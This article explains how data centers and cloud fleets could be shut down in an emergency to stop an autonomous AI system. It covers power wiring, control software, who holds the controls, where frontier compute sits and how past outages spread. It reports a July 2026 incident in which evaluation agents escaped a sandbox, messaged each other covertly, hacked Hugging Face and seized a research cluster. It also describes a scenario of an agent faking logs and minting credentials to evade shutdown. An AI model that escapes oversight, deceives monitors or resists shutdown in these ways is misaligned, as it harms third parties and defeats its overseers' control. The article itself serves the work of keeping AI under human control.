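# Emergency shutdown of data centers and cloud compute fleets

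## What a data center shutdown involves

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Cloud companies own or lease fleets of these sites and rent out the computers inside, and the largest AI systems run there. An emergency shutdown is a fast, deliberate stop to some or all of that computing. Fire and failed cooling are the familiar reasons for one. A newer reason is loss of control, when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. Writers on that subject often use "kill switch" to mean any prepared way of stopping an AI system quickly, through software, the network, the chips or the power supply.

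The word "switch" is slightly misleading. Axios wrote in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* in September 2026 that "there's no single plug to pull" because powerful AI systems run across many computers at once. The wiring of a large site and the division of control among several companies are two other reasons.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Electricity reaches a large site from the utility's high-voltage transmission lines through one or more dedicated substations, where transformers lower the voltage and disconnecting devices can separate the site from the grid. Switchgear (banks of heavy switches and circuit breakers) then splits the supply among feeders. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes a template in which each feeder serves one "power POD", a repeatable block of equipment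 supporting, for example, 2.5 megawatts of computing. Inside the block, a second transformer lowers the voltage again, and a switchboard passes the current to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has backup batteries. Power distribution units then carry the current to the racks that hold the servers.

If the utility supply fails, the batteries carry the load for the seconds or minutes that a standby generator needs to start. An automatic transfer switch then moves the block onto the generator without any action by an operator.

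In this template, a site with 100 megawatts of computing has 40 blocks in seven halls, with 40 generators, 40 transfer switches and 160 UPS modules. A 500-megawatt site has 200 generators and 800 UPS modules. These are base-case planning figures that exclude spare units, so a real site may well have more. Some servers draw power from two independent paths, so opening a breaker on one path leaves them running.

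Opening the breaker at the substation cuts off one source of power and brings two others online. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that on July 22, 2026, after a transmission line fault, many data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and the grid lost roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand. Such a drop in demand on the grid does not mean that the computers have stopped.

The equipment that delivers power to AI racks is changing as the racks use more electricity. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a move from alternating to direct current inside the building, and eventually to solid-state transformers that connect directly to the medium-voltage supply. That would change which devices sit between the grid and a rack, and so where an operator could disconnect the rack.

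### From a request to a running machine

A customer who wants a machine sends a request to the provider's control plane, the software that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources. According to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, the control plane then has to find a physical computer with room, allocate network connections, prepare storage, generate credentials and add security rules. The new machine then becomes part of the data plane, which consists of the running machines, storage and network paths that do the customer's work.

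AI jobs usually have a scheduler on top of this, which decides which chips run which job. A training run, which produces a model, can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. It regularly saves its progress in checkpoints, from which it can resume after an interruption. Inference means running a finished model for users. The model stays loaded on many machines, and a user's question goes to one of them without a new request to the control plane.

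AWS designs its systems so that trouble in the control plane does not spread to the data plane. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a launched machine does not need the control plane to keep running, or even to start again after a reboot. This makes a fleet harder to halt. Deleting a machine is a control-plane action, so if the control plane has failed or been deliberately shut off, operators can't launch new machines or remove old ones by the normal means.

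Providers group their sites into regions and divide each region into availability zones built to fail independently. Failover automatically transfers work from a failed machine, zone or region to a healthy one. This makes an accident in one building tolerable, but it can also undo a shutdown that covers only one building by moving the work elsewhere.

### Who holds the controls

A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that runs its own very large cloud fleet. It typically controls the servers and cloud software, as well as the building at its own sites. In a colocation facility, the owner supplies power, cooling and space, while tenants own and run the servers. The owner can cut power to a tenant's hall but ordinarily cannot pick out one job among thousands.

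Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often sit between the two. CoreWeave leases data center space in several countries and runs its own servers, network and scheduling software there, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. At the end of 2025 it operated 43 sites with more than 850 megawatts of active power. CoreWeave can stop a customer's job with its own software, but it may need the landlord to cut power at the breakers in a leased building.

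OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, divides control among more companies. According to a press report quoted by the blogger Siegler, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, and Oracle is the tenant on a 15-year lease. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists Oracle as owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and puts the computing equipment at 824 megawatts. The first phase runs on Oracle's cloud, according to Crusoe (2025). OpenAI can presumably end its own jobs there, and Oracle can stop the machines that run them. But Epoch AI does not list Oracle as the facility's operator, so the people who operate the breakers probably work for neither company.

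### What "halted" can mean

In the weakest form of shutdown, a data center accepts no new jobs, but jobs already running continue, possibly for weeks. A stronger shutdown also ends the running jobs but leaves the machines on and ready for use. Cutting the power stops all computation, but the disks keep the checkpoints and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so work can resume when power returns. The most thorough shutdown also makes the data unusable, for instance by locking the files away or destroying the keys that decrypt them.

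If an order to "shut it down" doesn't specify what that means, the people carrying it out may choose the interpretation that takes the least effort. The ambiguity also makes shutdown speeds hard to compare, because a site that can refuse new jobs within moments may take much longer to power off every machine.

### Adding up the time

The time to stop a single site is the total time it takes to detect the problem, decide to act, reach the person who can act, execute the stop, and confirm that the computing has ceased. If the method is a power cut, the stored energy also has to run down before that confirmation.

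When copies of a system run at several sites and every copy must stop, detection and decision happen once and the remaining steps happen at each site:

total = detect + decide + the largest site value of (reach + execute + run down + confirm)

The largest value is the one that counts because the system keeps running until its last copy shuts down. In an example with invented times, detection takes 40 minutes, the decision takes 30 minutes, and there are three sites.

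| Invented site | Reach | Execute | Run down | Confirm | Site total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: provider's own building, software stop | 5 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| B: neocloud in leased space, software stop | 25 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| C: colocation hall, tenant unreachable, power cut | 90 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 150 |

The total is 70 plus 150 minutes, or 3 hours 40 minutes. An instantaneous switch at site A would not shorten it, but a working phone number for site C that cut the 90 minutes to 30 would save an hour.

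The sum also holds only if different people contact the three sites at the same time. If one person calls A, B and C in that order, work at site C starts half an hour later and the sum grows to 4 hours 10 minutes. Calling C first avoids that delay but leaves the copies at A running 90 minutes longer. If there is a fourth site that nobody has listed, the sum has no upper limit.

### The Hugging Face incident

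An incident in July 2026 provides real figures for some of these terms. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents stuck on very hard tasks found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet. They looked for solutions at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events. By then, the company had removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose model was responsible.

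OpenAI was slower to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and staff traced it to the same evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, according to OpenAI's technical report. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. By July 20, OpenAI had blocked new launches of the evaluation. By July 23, staff reported that all work involving the model family had shut down, with the weights locked. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives.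 On July 29, it shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed.

The first stops came within hours of the alert, and the last known copy was removed ten days after it. The ten days include more than the time needed to carry out the shutdown, because OpenAI expanded what had to stop as it investigated. Still, OpenAI was stopping its own research workloads and had no court order to wait for. Its response was carried out entirely in software and covered three of the four senses of "halted": OpenAI blocked new runs, ended running ones, and moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage, where it began changing their encryption keys.

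OpenAI has since required responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The company's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. In Congress, two House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

### A ladder of responses

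*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026) arranges the possible responses on a ladder of six rungs. Cutting electricity is at the top because it is the least precise and most costly step.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
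| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; canceling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
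| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The example is deliberately moderate in scale. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in leased colocation space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments that it labels consulting fees. Rung 1 fails because the agent feeds the firm false logs. Rung 2 fails because the agent creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so there is no complete list of credentials to cancel. Rung 3 fails because the license gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. That leaves the building, the network and the grid as places to intervene.

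All the rungs would have to fail together for a shutdown to fail, but Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause several failures at once. It could deceive or coerce the people who would order a stop, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order. The argument is sound, but the real-world signs they cite concern only the first two rungs: agents that may evade monitoring in tests, and agents that have picked up credentials their operators did not know about. They also set aside the case of an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order, and concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work against such an agent.

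The ladder ranks responses by bluntness, not by speed. Reaching every network carrier that serves a site could easily take longer than having a cooperative operator shut the site down, even though operator shutdown is one rung lower.

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers another classification, based on the level of intervention, from chips and buildings up through networks and software. It gives each level one or more "owners", the parties with technical control of the stop. An owner need not be the company that built the AI system. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. An infrastructure intervention can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a network intervention can block one address or a great many. The "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's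 MuleSoft unit, a commercial product described by Axios, already offers a similar range and can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account.

An operator who knows which racks matter may be able to shut down only those, so shutting a facility is not always the single act that the ladder suggests. Identifying the racks takes time, however, and a broader shutdown requires less of that knowledge, so an official in a hurry may choose it and accept the damage to everyone else in the building. Ji and colleagues propose that whoever issues an order first establish where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked.

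## Where frontier AI compute sits

To stop a particular AI system, an official first needs to know which buildings it runs in. The most detailed public map comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The map covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

AI chips vary widely in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into "H100 equivalents". One equivalent is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 8-bit arithmetic. These are the five largest operating campuses:

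| Campus | Power for computing (megawatts) | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Chips | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | Nvidia | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Nvidia | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Probably Nvidia | Meta | Meta |
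| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Nvidia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |

The five campuses have 28 percent of the power on the list but a smaller share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Colossus 2 would have about 7 percent of that total and the five campuses together 24 percent, but the true shares are probably lower because chipmakers have sold many more chips since then.

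Electricity demand is an imperfect guide to compute, so a grid operator's list of its biggest customers may not rank data centers correctly by compute. New Carlisle can draw a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less compute, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent chips.

The size of the largest individual site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin now has about 446,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4.5 million by the second quarter of 2028.

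### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A few companies own most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

Some of the companies that build the leading models are mostly tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025:

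- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100 equivalents
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta's AI lab: 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX: 0.6 million

The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Even so, Epoch AI thinks the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. An order that stopped all five labs' compute would leave the rest running, including other cloud customers' work and the systems that choose advertisements.

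A single campus can also have several users. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use the Colossus 2 campus (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*). SpaceX wrote in a stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model there and renting capacity to Anthropic. Cutting power to the whole campus to stop one of these companies would also stop the other two.

Hyperscalers do not always own the buildings they use. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the data center company QTS built that campus, and Microsoft is its tenant.

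### Why training gathers in a few places

To train a large model, a developer splits the work across thousands of chips. At each step, every chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change. The chips combine their results before the next step begins, so if some results arrive late, the other chips have to wait.

Developers therefore want very fast links between chips, and the fastest links are short. In Microsoft's Fairwater design, up to 72 chips in one rack exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*. The network beyond the rack runs at 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second. Longer links also add delay. Light in optical fiber takes about a millionth of a second to cross a large building and more than five thousandths of a second to travel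 700 miles.

Microsoft intends to train models across its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets sites in different states work on the same training job. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company spread the project out partly to draw on several power sources without exhausting any one of them.

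This has made training less dependent on a single campus, but probably not by much so far. Epoch AI judged in mid-2026 that training clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon, and that companies had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. Stopping a frontier training run still usually means stopping part of one campus. If two campuses share a run, stopping either one would probably hold up the other, at least until staff restarted the job without the missing chips.

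However, large training runs are only part of AI research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Many experiments need far fewer chips than a frontier training run, so they can run at smaller sites. An order to halt "training" at the largest campuses could miss these experiments.

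### Why finished models spread out

Copies of a trained model don't need to communicate with each other, so a company can run them wherever it has suitable chips. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. As Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to see than the sites that could have trained it.

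Being close to users is a fairly weak reason to spread copies of a chatbot's model across locations, because a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second, while a long answer takes many seconds to generate. Rules about keeping data inside a country may matter more to some customers.

The shortage of chips is a stronger reason. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors customer demand exceeds its compute. A company in that position uses whatever capacity it can get, even from rivals. SpaceX, which trains its own models, now rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google.

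Neoclouds add smaller sites. Globaïa (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists a 28-megawatt CoreWeave site in a Core Scientific data center in Dalton, Georgia. Another CoreWeave site, in Norway, has 42 megawatts. OpenAI may use both, but Epoch AI labels that "speculative".

Cloud companies sell other developers' models to their own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, and Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may have no operational control over the machines running its model. A developer that shut down its own service might therefore need the cloud company's help to stop the remaining copies.

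Epoch AI estimates the size of this second channel for Anthropic from financial figures in press reports. Cloud companies received about $360 million in 2025 as their share of Claude sales. If that was between 20 and 40 percent of what customers paid, the sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so serving Claude through clouds probably used only about 10 percent of the total. The machines Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

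A reseller that only passes its customers' requests to Anthropic or Amazon creates no new copy of the model, and its service ends when theirs does. A reseller makes a shutdown harder only if it holds the weights and runs them itself. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for download. The developer then has no list of where others run the model and no way to shut those copies down.

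### Following Claude across its suppliers

One developer's models can be spread across several suppliers and types of chip, as Claude is. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with more from SpaceX. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips and has written software that assigns work to particular chips and clouds. Epoch AI also lists CoreWeave as a supplier in 2026.

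Amazon's part is the easiest to find. In October 2025, Amazon said that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in a project called Rainier. Albergotti reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (2025) that the project covered sites in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi, and that most of the chips were serving users. The Indiana site is in New Carlisle, and the Mississippi site is probably the campus in Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, which marks Anthropic's presence there as speculative.

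SpaceX supplies capacity at both Colossus campuses. Lake Mariner, which uses Google's AI chips (TPUs), grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100 equivalents on October 31, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table lists the neocloud Fluidstack as the site's owner. Anthropic's prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider for "Anthropic Direct", a program in which Anthropic leases chips and partners run dedicated buildings for it. The first such building opened this year.

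It is much harder to tell which of the other suppliers' sites run Claude. Anthropic rents many chips from Google, but Epoch AI's table doesn't link Claude to any of Google's own campuses, or to any Microsoft or CoreWeave campus. The names of the cloud regions that customers see don't identify buildings. The estimates also treat Claude as a whole, so an official can't use them to find which site has a particular version.

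To stop Claude everywhere, Anthropic's staff and at least some of these suppliers would have to act. Anthropic's scheduling software could help by showing where the company's own work is running. But the software can presumably also send work to another cloud when one becomes unavailable, so staff would have to stop it too.

### What the site data leave out

Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and some are based on little evidence. Analysts often infer a building's power from the cooling equipment on its roof. At an Alibaba campus in Zhangbei, China, they noticed snow in the fans of some chillers and took it as a sign that those chillers were off. The Abilene total includes two buildings that Epoch AI counts as open mainly because an earlier building took seven months to go from the same stage of construction to operation.

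Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated November 6, put New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. A newer list puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. According to the November 6 ranking, about 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The data can also be weeks out of date. Oracle said on September 10 that six of Abilene's eight buildings were ready, but Epoch AI's list showed only four until October 28. An official who used the list between those dates would have missed a third of the compute there.

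Identifying who uses a site is harder still, because satellite images can show cooling equipment but not rental contracts. Epoch AI therefore grades its attributions as confident, likely or speculative, and names no user for some sites. Google's campuses are also hard to attribute because, according to Epoch AI, Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other businesses and outside cloud customers. Even at a site with one known user, the public can't see which halls are used to train models and which to serve them.

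### How many sites hold most of a developer's compute

With those limits in mind, it is possible to count how many sites would have to stop to remove 50 or 90 percent of a developer's known compute. The method is to list the sites from largest to smallest and add them up until the total passes the target. For Anthropic, leaving out Colossus 2 because its share of that campus is unknown, the latest figures give this result:

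| Site | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 46% |
| Lake Mariner | 293,000 | 63% |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | 78% |
| Amazon Madison | 214,000 | 90% |
| Amazon Ridgeland | 170,000 | 100% |

Two sites together hold more than 50 percent of Anthropic's compute, and four hold just over 90 percent. If Anthropic had all of Colossus 2, it would still take two sites to pass 50 percent, but five to pass 90. If Anthropic is not at the Madison site after all, New Carlisle alone holds more than 50 percent.

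By the same method, it would take two sites to pass 50 percent of OpenAI's compute and four to pass 90 percent, from a list of five: Abilene, the two Fairwater campuses and two older Microsoft sites. This counts every site OpenAI shares with Microsoft as entirely OpenAI's. Google's compute is much more spread out. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, it was at 14 operating campuses, and it would take five of them to pass 50 percent and 11 to pass 90 percent. Some of that compute belongs to cloud customers, possibly including Anthropic.

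All these answers are limited because they count only known sites. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's total compute was 1.19 million H100 equivalents. It could place about 470,000 of those at New Carlisle and perhaps 200,000 more in Mississippi. Stopping both campuses would have removed about 56 percent of the total, or 39 to 80 percent given the uncertainty in that total. The rest was mostly on chips rented from Amazon and Google in buildings that Epoch AI could not identify, so stopping every known site would not have removed 90 percent.

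Shutting down a handful of campuses would therefore severely disrupt a developer's operations and probably stop its largest training runs. To stop nearly all of its computing, an official would need records from the developer or its suppliers.

### How little one copy needs

A single copy of a model is a much smaller target. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working space

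An open-weight model with one trillion weights, about the size of the largest open-weight releases of 2025, fills one terabyte at one byte per weight. Allowing another quarter for working space brings the total to 1.25 terabytes. The 72 chips in a Fairwater rack share about 14 terabytes of memory, or 194 gigabytes each, so seven chips are enough to hold it, and a typical server has eight. If the operator compresses the weights to half a byte each, four chips are enough.

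Epoch AI's figures for chips of this type imply that eight of them, with their supporting equipment, draw about 17 kilowatts, roughly the electricity use of 13 average American homes. By the same figures, the eight chips supply about 20 H100 equivalents, or about one-millionth of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The Abilene campus alone has enough power for some 49,000 copies at eight chips each.

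One copy of a model could not replace a commercial service with hundreds of millions of users, but it could keep an agent running. It would be very hard to detect from outside. Epoch AI usually tracks only sites that will draw at least about 100 megawatts at full size, roughly 6,000 times what this copy draws. Shutting down every site Epoch tracks would not stop a copy in a university server room.

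Finding such copies would require records of where the chips are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes that governments track chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and possibly gather AI chips into a small number of registered data centers. Barnett and colleagues think shipment tracking faces no technical obstacle, but that chips able to securely verify their own location are far less ready. They warn that tracking will get harder the longer governments wait. Their plan for an emergency halt would exempt consumer computers if possible, unless dangerous systems turned out to need very little hardware.

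## Stopping workloads through the cloud's control software

Once an operator knows which machines run an AI system, the quickest way to stop them is usually to send a command through the cloud's control software. Nobody has to enter a building, and the command can target a single customer or job. Several commands can be used to stop a workload, but most leave something running.

### What each command stops

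Suppose a provider has to stop an agent that runs on several thousand rented machines and holds valid credentials, the keys and tokens that prove who is making a request. Revoking the credentials prevents the agent from launching machines or opening storage through the control plane, but it does not stop programs that are already running. Some tokens also stay valid until they expire, unless the provider can reject them sooner.

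The effects can be uneven. In May 2021, a fault in Google's internal permissions prevented some of its services from reaching the jobs they depended on. This caused intermittent delays and errors over 10 hours and 45 minutes rather than a clean halt (ghoul-ssz, 2021, reproducing Google's report).

A quota caps how much of a service a customer can use. If the provider sets a customer's machine quota to zero, the customer can't launch new machines, but existing ones normally keep running. If the provider sets the quota on requests to a hosted model to zero, it rejects the customer's next request, although the model stays loaded on the chips.

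Canceling a job in the scheduler ends the computation. The scheduler typically signals each process to exit, waits for a short grace period (30 seconds by default in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters) and then kills whatever remains. A training run loses the work since its last checkpoint. The machines stay on and can run other jobs.

"Draining" is a riskier word to put in an order because its meaning varies between systems. In Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, a draining machine accepts no new jobs but finishes the ones it has, however long they take. In Kubernetes, draining a machine evicts its work, which normally restarts on another machine. Google's engineers use the word for moving traffic. When network links in Oregon became congested in August 2026, the engineers used emergency "traffic draining" to steer work away from the damaged part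 of the network, according to Google Cloud (2026).

Cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines, software-defined computers that each occupy all or part of a physical server. To stop one, the control plane checks that the caller has permission, finds the server that hosts the machine and passes the command to software there. That software asks the machine's operating system to shut down and can force it off if it doesn't respond. The physical server stays powered, and the disks survive unless someone deletes them. In a large fleet, many controllers have to carry out the command. In an early description of Azure, Microsoft said it grouped servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controller, so stopping the virtual machines on 100,000 servers would have involved about 100 controllers.

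An operator can also make machines unreachable by withdrawing their network routes, the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic for a block of internet addresses. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, accidentally did this to some of its customers. The incident affected Laravel Cloud, a hosting service, for about 3 hours and 15 minutes, though its applications and databases kept working (Laravel, 2026). Withdrawing routes could therefore end a chatbot's service to the public without interrupting a training run, which mainly needs the links inside its own site. Some Cloudflare customers restored their routes themselves from the company's dashboard, so a provider using this method on purpose would also have to lock the customer's controls.

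An agent that can still launch machines may do so faster than staff can stop them, so staff should first revoke its credentials and set its quota to zero. They also have to turn off any automatic replacement of stopped machines before they cancel the jobs and stop the machines. They need their own credentials and network access until they have confirmed the shutdown, which is a good reason to leave any broad withdrawal of routes until last.

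### Why changes normally go out in stages

Cloud providers run the same software in many places, so a single bad change can break all of them. To limit the damage, providers release most changes gradually. Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, receives web traffic at more than 200 sites worldwide and passes it to customers' applications. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that new software takes two to three weeks to reach every site, and security data takes more than 12 hours. Customers' changes to their own settings historically went worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, because customers expect them to take effect quickly.

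Even the fast changes roll out in stages, first to a few test sites and then to progressively larger groups. Automated checks measure errors and delays at each stage and block the next stage if either is too high. After a successful release, the system saves the settings as the "last known good" version and can return to them if a later change fails.

A shutdown command would probably fail the first of these checks. The machines at the test sites would stop responding, as intended, and the release system would treat that as a fault and restore the previous settings. An emergency stop therefore needs a way to bypass the checks or permission to override them.

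Google had prepared a narrow version of such a path before its outage on June 12, 2025. When engineers added a new quota check to the software that approves requests to Google's cloud services, they included a "red button" to turn off that part of the software. The check crashed worldwide, and they had to use the button. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), they identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25, and had applied it in every region within 40. Even a switch built in advance for this specific software took about half an hour to take effect everywhere after engineers knew the cause.

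Bypassing the checks can also cause an outage. Azure Front Door's protection system had correctly blocked some faulty settings, but on October 9, 2025, engineers cleaned up the stuck data by hand in a way that bypassed the protection. ghoul-ssz's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's review, puts the first customer impact 20 minutes after the cleanup began and the peak another 85 minutes later.

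Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures so that nobody can bypass the protection, even for internal maintenance. As of December 2025, it had also lengthened the release of customer settings to about 45 minutes, although it planned to return closer to the old speed. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that halts unusually large or fast route withdrawals, and it has since finished a wider program to make configuration changes safer. These changes make accidental shutdowns less likely, but they could also delay a deliberate one unless the provider has built in an authorized exception.

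### How fast accidental changes have spread

Outages that companies caused themselves give some idea of how quickly one change can affect a fleet. The figures below come mainly from the companies' own reports, including AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The times for two Microsoft outages come from copies of its notices, in IsDown's *Information* (2025) for the October 29 outage and ghoul-ssz's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026) for the February one.

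| Outage | Trigger | Time to spread | Reach | First impact to full recovery | Did running machines stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 4, 2021 | Maintenance command that cut its internal network | Minutes | All its services | About 6 hours | No, but many went idle |
| CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024 | Faulty security update | Within 78 minutes | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Days, for many | Yes |
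| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | Blank fields in a quota policy | Seconds | Requests to cloud services in every region | Up to 2 h 40 min | No |
| Azure Front Door, October 9, 2025 | Manual cleanup of faulty settings | 85 minutes to peak | About 6% in Europe, 16% in Africa | 8 h 10 min | Some traffic servers failed |
| AWS, October 19–20, 2025 | Empty address record for a shared database | Immediate | One region | 14 h 32 min | Mostly no |
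| Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025 | Incompatible settings | Probably 5 to 10 minutes, then a delayed crash | Every application on the service | 8 h 20 min | Traffic servers failed |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Oversized settings file | Minutes | Much of its traffic | Nearly 6 hours | Traffic software crashed |
| Azure, February 2–3, 2026 | Security job applied to the wrong storage accounts | At most 3 h 15 min | Virtual machine management in many regions | 12 h 2 min | Apparently not |
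| Cloudflare, February 20, 2026 | Faulty cleanup task | 50 minutes | 25% of the address blocks that customers bring themselves | 5 h 7 min | No |

The failure spread fastest through data that bypassed the staged rollout required for software. Google had released the faulty quota check region by region from May 29, but the flawed code did not run until a new policy arrived two weeks later. Google's databases copied that policy to every region within seconds. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, considers the lack of a gradual rollout for the policy the most embarrassing part of the episode.

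Cloudflare's November 2025 outage was similar. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare regularly sent new versions of that file to its whole network. The software that handled traffic there could not load the larger file and crashed.

On October 29, 2025, Azure Front Door rolled out faulty settings in stages, but the staged rollout did not catch the fault. The settings caused a crash only after a delay, so they passed every check and the system saved them as its last known good version. The main process on each affected server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

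Cloudflare's outage in February 2026 was slower because a task removed customers' address blocks one after another. It removed about 1,100 of 4,306 in 50 minutes, and at that rate would have taken about three and a quarter hours to remove them all. A deliberate stop that works through a long list one item at a time could be just as slow, even if the first command takes effect quickly.

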